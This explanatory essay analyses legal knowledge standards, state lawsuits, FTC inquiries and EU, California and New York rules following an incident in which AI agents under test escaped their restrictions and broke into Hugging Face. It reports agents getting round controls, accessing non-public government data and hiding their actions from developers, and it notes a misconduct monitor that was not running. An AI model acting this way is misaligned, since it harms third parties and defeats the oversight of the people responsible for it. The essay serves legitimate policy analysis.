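Courts ordinarily treat a company as knowing what its employees learn in the course of their work. If an OpenAI engineer whose job included reporting misbehaviour by AI agents saw them using a message board in May, a court could find that OpenAI knew about it in May, even if the engineer told no one.

Proving that a company knew something is harder when no single employee knew enough. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several smaller cheques at once, and the bank failed to report the withdrawals as the law required. The trial judge told the jury that the bank knew everything its employees knew together, so if one employee knew part of the reporting rule and others knew the rest, the bank knew all of it. The appeals court approved this instruction, reasoning that companies divide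 up information and shouldn't escape liability by doing so.

Other courts have resisted this idea of collective knowledge, especially in cases about false statements. In 2010 a federal appeals court in Washington heard the case of a contractor that had told the US nuclear regulator it had no conflicts of interest. The court rejected an instruction that let jurors combine what different employees knew, because this could turn several people's innocent knowledge into one guilty mind. Some courts handling securities fraud look instead at what the person who made or approved the statement knew. In 2008 a different appeals court allowed an exception, which doesn't require identifying the liar, for statements so dramatically false that someone senior must have known. An example would be a carmaker announcing that it had sold a million cars when it had sold none.

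These approaches could lead to opposite conclusions about OpenAI's "highly isolated" claim, because some staff had seen agents get around their restrictions in May and June. A court that combined all employees' knowledge would find that OpenAI knew the description was misleading. If the court considered only what the author knew, and nobody had told the author about those incidents, it would find an honest mistake. Looking only at the author is more sensible for fraud, because a lie requires a particular person who knows the statement is misleading. OpenAI could still be negligent, since a reasonable company would have asked its own teams before making such a statement.

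A company can't protect itself by deliberately avoiding the facts. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a maker of deep fryers copied a competitor's design and asked a lawyer to check for patents without mentioning the copying. The US Supreme Court held that people count as knowing a fact if they believe it is very probably true and deliberately avoid confirming it. A developer that suspected its system had a dangerous ability and cancelled the test for it might meet this standard, but one that never thought of the test would not.

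Courts learn what employees knew mainly by making companies produce documents and by questioning witnesses under oath. In a case like OpenAI's, the most useful evidence would be alerts, chat messages and the notes that responders wrote at the time. To preserve such evidence, the 15 state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, telling the company to retain all records relating "in any way" to the intrusion, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). If a company destroys records to keep them out of a lawsuit, a judge can let the jury assume that they were damaging.

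### California's suit over the Hugging Face attack

California sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, the company's nonprofit and commercial arms, on November 16, 2026. Attorney General Rob Bonta claims that OpenAI violated the Unfair Competition Law by making misleading statements about safety and letting its agents into other people's systems. He also claims that its testing was a public nuisance, meaning that it interfered with the rights or safety of a considerable number of people. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reported the next day that no court had ruled on either claim.

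According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Bonta's office calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The warnings that OpenAI's staff had already seen support this claim when the attack is described in such broad terms. "Entirely" would be hard to defend if the description included hundreds of agents organising the attack, but California doesn't need to show that OpenAI could foresee that detail to claim that its safeguards were inadequate.

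The state also alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that agents had escaped, in the words of CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The difference matters legally because a manager who ignored a warning may have been reckless, while one who missed it was at most negligent. Lawyers often make alternative allegations because they haven't yet seen the defendant's records. In the suit, Bonta also accuses OpenAI of "known testing of a dangerous product", as quoted in AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI knew that it was testing models with hacking skills, but the public evidence doesn't settle whether it knew that its network couldn't contain them.

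According to the complaint, OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The figure counts incidents the company reported, not confirmed attacks. Only incidents that OpenAI knew about before July 11, when the agents began breaking into Hugging Face, could have warned it of that attack. For instance, the complaint says that OpenAI's models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June. This was an important warning if staff learned of it that month. If they discovered it while searching old records in August, it shows that monitoring was poor, but not that anyone disregarded a warning.

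The state bases its claim about misleading statements on OpenAI's assurances that it ran its experiments under strict controls and constant oversight. OpenAI has acknowledged in its own reports that it wasn't running its misconduct monitor on the tests that led to the attack, which hurts its defense. California wouldn't have to prove that anyone lied, but it would have to show that the assurances were likely to deceive people and that they covered this kind of testing.

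The nuisance claim is less certain. California argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value, a comparison much like Hand's. In an earlier lead paint case, California courts held manufacturers liable for a public nuisance because they had promoted the paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous. OpenAI could argue that it didn't promote anything and didn't know its agents would get out. The state could reply that a company running its own experiment has much more control over the danger than a paint company has over paint it has already sold.

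OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appeared to single out the company over "a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab". He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened. The comparison with other companies is a reasonable complaint about whom California chose to sue, but it is a weak defence, and a similar one failed for the tugboat owners. It could help the state, because a danger that every lab has identified is easier to foresee. OpenAI would then want to show that the others identified it only after July, and some did disclose their incidents later. Improvements made after the attack don't show that OpenAI was careful before it, but they could persuade a judge that a court order is unnecessary.

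California is asking for up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by the two named defendants, the total would be

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. The total could be far larger if the court counted every person who saw a misleading statement. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct, and an order controlling how it tests models could matter more than any penalty.

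Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. He alleges in the complaint that the company answered his subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office. If the allegation is true, the state sued before seeing most of the internal evidence, which could make its case much stronger or weaker.

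### Florida's suit against OpenAI and Sam Altman

Florida sued OpenAI on June 1, before the Hugging Face attack, and named Altman as a defendant. Its ten counts are mostly about ordinary ChatGPT users. The state alleges that the chatbot encouraged suicide and violence, harmed teenagers and collected children's data, while OpenAI advertised it as safe and reliable. State prosecutors had earlier reviewed conversations between ChatGPT and the man accused of killing two people at Florida State University in April 2025.

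Florida's main allegations about knowledge are that OpenAI disregarded warnings from its own scientists and that Altman personally pushed out GPT-4o without enough safety review. Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT* adds that, according to the complaint, OpenAI squeezed the safety evaluation into one week to launch ahead of Google. Written warnings from before the launch would be strong evidence of recklessness, if Florida can produce them. A rushed evaluation alone suggests negligence more than recklessness, since the staff who hurried it may have honestly thought a week was enough.

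Much of Florida's evidence against Altman is about his character and OpenAI's motives. A diary kept by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggests that the company's leaders wanted to make money, but not that they knew ChatGPT would hurt anyone. Testimony by a former board member, Tasha McCauley, about a "toxic culture of lying" could make jurors less willing to believe Altman, but it doesn't show that he knew a particular statement was false. The state doesn't include him in the fraud count.

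To hold Altman liable, Florida has to show that he took part in the wrongdoing, not merely that he runs the company. It alleges that he personally chose which features went into the product. He has reserved the right to argue that Florida's courts have no power over him because he lives in California. He could win on that point without any court deciding what he knew.

OpenAI moved the case to federal court in July, arguing that one count depended on a federal children's privacy law. In September, Dickerson (2026) reported in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* that a federal judge had returned it to state court. The ruling decided only which court would hear the case, not whether the allegations are true.

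On September 28 Florida asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from developing new models without approval from independent experts, offering ChatGPT to minors, or marketing it as safe. According to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026), the state argued that OpenAI admits to providing a service "without fully knowing how it works". OpenAI replied that it had paused training of its most capable models and would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

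Florida's argument is good against a company that promises safety, since people who don't understand a product can't honestly guarantee it. It is weaker as proof of carelessness. Doctors prescribe some medicines without knowing exactly how they work, but they can still be careful by relying on trials and watching for side effects. OpenAI has a greater duty to test its models because it doesn't understand how they work internally, but a court would have to examine the tests before deciding whether it met that duty.

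Florida may not have to prove as much to get this order as a private person would. According to WPTV's *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (2026), the state argues that it need only show a substantial likelihood of winning, without separately proving that the harm would be irreparable. An injunction would mean the court thought Florida was likely to win at trial, but it would not be a finding that OpenAI had deceived anyone.

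Other cases raise similar questions. At least eight states had sued OpenAI over ChatGPT's effects on users by mid-November, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Survivors of the Florida State University shooting and relatives of victims have also sued OpenAI in federal court. Mathur-Ashton (2026), in *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*, reported on November 25 that OpenAI had asked the court to dismiss these suits, arguing that established law doesn't recognise such claims. Judges generally assume the alleged facts are true when considering such a request, so a ruling either way wouldn't establish what OpenAI knew about the gunman or the risk.

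### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency, can act against unfair or deceptive business practices without proving intent. It treats a statement or omission as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh. The unfairness test is a little like the Hand formula because it involves weighing harm against benefits, while deception depends on comparing what a company said with what was true.

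The agency began investigating OpenAI in 2023 over false statements that ChatGPT made about people and over the company's handling of data. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, to explain how they tested and monitored chatbots that act as companions for children and teenagers. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations of consumer protection law, and Axios reported later that month that it was also demanding testimony from Anthropic's executives.

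A subpoena does not mean the FTC has found a violation. But this inquiry could produce better evidence about foresight than either company has published. The agency can ask executives under oath when they first saw a test result and who else saw it, then compare their answers with dated records. If it finds deception, it usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement, but it can order the company to change its practices and seek heavy penalties if the company breaks the order.

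## Rules and incentives to look for dangerous capabilities

If the Federal Trade Commission asks when a company first saw a dangerous test result, an executive whose company never ran the test can truthfully answer "never". Rane argues more broadly in *The Foreseeability Paradox* that ordinary people can't predict what an AI system will do, because it makes mistakes that no person would make. She says its developer could learn much more by studying it, but has little incentive to do so or to share the results. One of her examples is an Uber self-driving car that hit a pedestrian because it had no concept of jaywalking.

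Fear of liability can weaken the incentive further, since a test that finds a danger leaves a dated record that the company knew about it. Looking for past incidents can also bring trouble, because the company may then have incidents to report that it would otherwise have missed. Anthropic found Claude's break-ins by searching its own records, and by October the EU was investigating both Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

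### What a developer saves by not testing

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model has a dangerous ability. A $2 million test is certain to find the ability if it exists, and removing it costs another $10 million. If the developer leaves it in, the ability will do $100 million of damage to other people. The table compares what the developer pays if it is liable only for dangers it knew about with what it pays if it is also liable for dangers it should have known about.

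| | Liable only for what it knew | Also liable for what it should have known |
|---|---|---|
| Tests, danger present | $12 million | $12 million |
| Tests, no danger | $2 million | $2 million |
| Doesn't test, danger present | $0 | $100 million |
| Doesn't test, no danger | $0 | $0 |

If only actual knowledge counts, the developer saves money by not testing, whether or not the danger exists. Testing costs it an average of

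10% × $12 million + 90% × $2 million = $3 million

while not testing costs it nothing, although other people lose $10 million on average. If the developer is also liable for what it should have known, that $10 million becomes its own expected cost, and testing saves it $7 million.

But this works only if victims can prove that a reasonable test would have found the danger. If they succeed in a quarter of cases, skipping the test costs the developer $2.5 million on average, which is less than testing. In this example, victims have to win at least 30% of the time to make testing worth the money, which may be hard because the developer holds most of the evidence. Negligence law gives developers some reason to test, but perhaps not enough.

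### Rane's presumptions

Rane wants courts to presume, unless someone produces evidence otherwise, that an AI system is less predictable than a person and that nobody should use one where its decisions could seriously harm people. Regulators would presume that people will think AI systems are more human than they are, so developers would have to test for the effects of that mistake. After a crash like Uber's, the company couldn't blame the pedestrian for failing to predict how its car would behave.

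A developer could rebut the presumptions by publishing a detailed analysis of how its system behaves and fails. It could also have independent testers try a representative sample of real uses and let outsiders check the data and code, confidentially if necessary. It would need a new review before using the system for a different purpose. In the example above, these rules would make victims more likely to win against a developer that hadn't tested, because the missing evidence would count against it.

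She also suggests rewards and, in some cases, safe harbours, which protect a company from liability if it shares what it finds. American aviation has had a similar arrangement since the 1970s. Pilots who promptly report their unintentional mistakes to a system run by NASA usually avoid penalties, and regulators hear about near misses that pilots might otherwise hide. If a developer promptly reported a dangerous ability, an AI safe harbour could stop claimants from using the report against it, but still leave the developer liable if it then released the model without fixing the problem.

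Some of Rane's proposals would be hard to apply to general-purpose models. Nobody can assemble a representative sample of a model's uses before customers have invented them. The presumption against using AI where it could cause serious harm would put the burden of proof on a hospital even if its system made fewer mistakes than its doctors. It would be fairer to ask whether the system is safer than whatever it replaces.

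The weakest part of the proposal is her suggestion that a company might bear less responsibility for accidents if it had published data showing that its car sometimes fails around pedestrians. A pedestrian is unlikely to have read the data and didn't choose the car. If anything, the company's knowledge gives it more reason to keep the car off the road.

Rane also overstates how little developers disclose. She writes that the makers of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini don't publish any tests of how their systems could go wrong, but *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) cites published test results for models from all three companies. Developers evidently have some reasons to test already, such as their reputations and their own safety policies. The incentive she describes is more likely to affect which tests they choose and how hard they look than whether they test at all.

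### What the law requires before anyone is hurt

Lawmakers can also require developers to test for dangerous capabilities, so that testing doesn't depend on what a lawsuit might cost. The European Union and California already have such rules for the most powerful models. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| | European Union | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must the developer assess? | Systemic risks, throughout the model's life | Catastrophic risks, including those from internal use | The same as in California |
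| What must it report? | Its risk assessment, and serious incidents within 2 to 15 days | Critical safety incidents, within 15 days | Critical safety incidents, within 72 hours |
| What must it publish? | A summary of the training data and, where needed, of its safety reports | Its safety framework, and a report on each new frontier model | The same as in California |
| Does finding an unforeseen ability trigger a duty? | Yes, if it undermines the earlier assessment | Not by itself | Not by itself |

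The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, according to European Commission guidelines (2025). Its developer must evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Developers can show that they meet these duties by following a voluntary code of practice drafted by independent experts. Developers who follow the code must complete its full risk assessment before releasing such a model in the EU and before any significant update, according to CSET.

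Some duties begin earlier. BDO's *Navigating the AI Act* describes a model's life cycle as starting with the large pretraining run. Pistillo, of the safety organisation Apollo Research, points out that under the code a developer may keep developing or using a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. If it later learns something that undermines this judgement, it has to revise its report to the EU's AI Office. For example, a developer that discovered a month after release that its model could shut down power stations would have to revise its report, even if nobody had used the model that way.

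The code's deadlines for reporting incidents depend on the type of harm. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists deadlines of two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and 15 days for serious damage to health, property or the environment. The code allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a report must include the chain of events and a root cause analysis, updates are due every four weeks, and a final report is due within 60 days of resolving the incident.

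These deadlines run from when the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement, which could give it a reason not to find out. The code partly deals with this by requiring developers to look for incidents, including in media reports and research papers. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission considers it essential that developers start tracking relevant information before anything goes wrong.

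Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, roughly those of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. A developer that discovers an unexpected ability must follow its own framework. The law also prohibits misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that reassures the public without checking may not meet the reasonableness requirement.

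California's SB 53 covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models fell below the California threshold, so the duty to publish a report on each new frontier model may not apply to some of the models most likely to have new abilities.

New York will require the same frameworks and reports as California, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. It will also let the public report incidents and require developers to state whether an incident involved internal use. A new office in the state's financial regulator will administer the RAISE Act. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* explains that large developers must file a disclosure statement before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state, and will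 share the cost of administering it.

The penalties differ widely. The EU can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales, or $600 million for a company that sells $20 billion a year. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, less than the cost of the test in the example above. New York's is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and private citizens can't sue under the law, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. Congress could override both state laws. The White House was urging it to do so in March, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

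### An attack that California's law left out

California's law didn't require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack, because a critical safety incident generally has to involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, and the theft of credentials and code doesn't qualify. KQED points out that the law also excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

That exclusion may be narrower than KQED suggests. The law also requires developers to report incidents in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls, if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. It exempts evaluations designed to elicit such deception, but OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking. California could therefore argue that the agents' attempts to hide what they were doing were reportable, though it would still have to show that they met the risk condition.

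Even when a developer must report an incident, the report goes to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, and the public may never hear of it. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, told KQED that he still thinks it is strong but doesn't consider the work finished. New York's shorter reporting deadline won't help if its regulator defines incidents as narrowly as California does, though the regulator will have the power to write more detailed rules.

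Fifteen state attorneys general asked OpenAI in a letter to stop the tests until it could show they were safe, and to protect employees who report harmful conduct, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. OpenAI could have refused. In Europe, independent experts who advise the Commission worry that many incidents go unreported, according to Euronews reporting cited in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

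### Whether Europe's rules cover testing

The EU's definition of an incident is broader, but lawyers disagree about whether its rules apply to a test. The AI Act "does not apply to any research, testing or development activity" on a model before its developer places it on the market or puts it into service. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that this exemption clearly covers testing, and that it is a stretch to say an escaping agent has been put into service.

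A Commission official replied that the Commission won't enforce the Act during testing, but can enforce it if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares such an escape to that of a virus from a laboratory. It also told MLex (2026) that internal use might count as placing a model on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, objected that this doesn't give companies enough legal certainty.

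The Act does cover testing in real-world conditions, but it defines this as testing outside the laboratory to gather data, which doesn't describe an accidental escape. Pistillo draws a more workable distinction. He reads the Act as not covering experiments before a company puts a model to use, but covering the company's own use afterwards, unless the model exists solely for scientific research. Anthropic's staff were using Mythos Preview for ordinary work from February, so the Act could have applied to it then, at least if some of that use was in the EU. OpenAI's hacking test looks more like an experiment.

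OpenAI's position is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that attacked Hugging Face. According to KQED, OpenAI described another of those models as "pre-release", but didn't describe GPT-5.6 Sol that way. If GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale in the EU, an exemption for work done before release would be unlikely to cover it.

Narrowing the exemption could also lead developers to run fewer tests, if every test exposes them to a fine. The Commission's position mostly avoids this, because developers would be penalized for containing their tests badly but not for running them. This would be a sensible rule, though the Act's text doesn't clearly contain it.

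The European Commission could open investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. As of December 6, the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies and had not accused either of breaking the law.

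### Who should find out, and who should pay

Several proposals would go further than these laws. They differ mainly in who has to look for the danger and who bears the cost.

| Proposal | Who must find out | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Independent investigation of serious incidents | Outside researchers, with the developer's help | Mostly the developer, in staff time and computing |
| Evaluators inside companies | The government | Taxpayers, unless developers pay a levy |
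| Liability for unintended actions | The developer | The developer, if there is harm |
| A waiting period | The developer and outside testers | The developer and its customers, through delay |

METR wants companies to log incidents in which agents deliberately act against their users' intentions, and to let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. It had already documented 44 such incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, the researchers would need to interview staff, run the models involved and search the training data for similar behaviour. They might also remove some of the data to see whether the behaviour disappears.

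Such investigations would be slow and expensive. METR says a full one could take weeks or months, and retraining even part of a large model uses a lot of computing power. Investigators who need a company's permission may also soften their criticism, and some worries of this kind affected drafting decisions in the review of OpenAI's agents. A legal right of access would help, but companies might still fear that claimants will use the findings against them. American law deals with this problem after plane crashes by keeping the official investigators' reports out of lawsuits for damages while letting claimants use the underlying facts.

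An investigation also comes after the harm, whereas evaluators inside a company could warn of danger earlier. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes a discussion draft in the US Congress, the SAFE AI Act, that would place government evaluators inside AI companies. An evaluator who had seen the alert about OpenAI's agents on June 27 could have asked why the tests were continuing.

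Companies have reason to worry that someone with access to an unreleased model could leak it or have it stolen. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that when OpenAI offered the EU access to a hacking model in May, officials couldn't say what precautions they would take. Evaluators could also lose their independence if they rely on the company's experts to explain its systems, or hope to work there later. Rane mentions the related case of Boeing, whose employees did some of the US regulator's safety work on its planes. To avoid this, a government needs enough experts of its own, and they are expensive. The EU was adding 38 people to its AI Office in July, according to Fortune (2026).

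The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. If claimants didn't have to prove fault, they would no longer need to show that a reasonable test would have found the danger. In the earlier example, a developer that skipped the test would then pay $10 million on average, however hard the case was to prove. It would therefore have a reason to look for dangers that a court would not have expected it to find.

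Liability works badly for very large harms, because a company can't pay more than it has. If a developer worth $50 billion could cause $500 billion in damage, it risks only a tenth of what others would lose and may spend too little on prevention. Victims also have to know whom to sue. Hugging Face didn't know who had attacked it until OpenAI made the connection. A developer that expected to pay for any harm it traced to its own agents might investigate less thoroughly, so liability would need to come with a duty to keep records and report incidents.

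In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. A 24-hour review missed the worst behaviour of Mythos Preview, which came to light over about six weeks of internal use, so a wait of this length could be enough to reveal similar problems. It would help only if staff kept using the model for other work and somebody studied what it did.

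The wait also depends on deciding which models are "much stronger". A developer could avoid it by making several small improvements, none of them large enough to count. Rivals in countries without the rule wouldn't have to wait, and customers would get better models later.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's wider plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. He has a point about mandatory assessments and outside testing, which a large company can afford more easily than a small competitor. The objection is weaker against the waiting period, which would mostly delay Anthropic and its largest rivals because few small companies have a model strong enough to trigger it.
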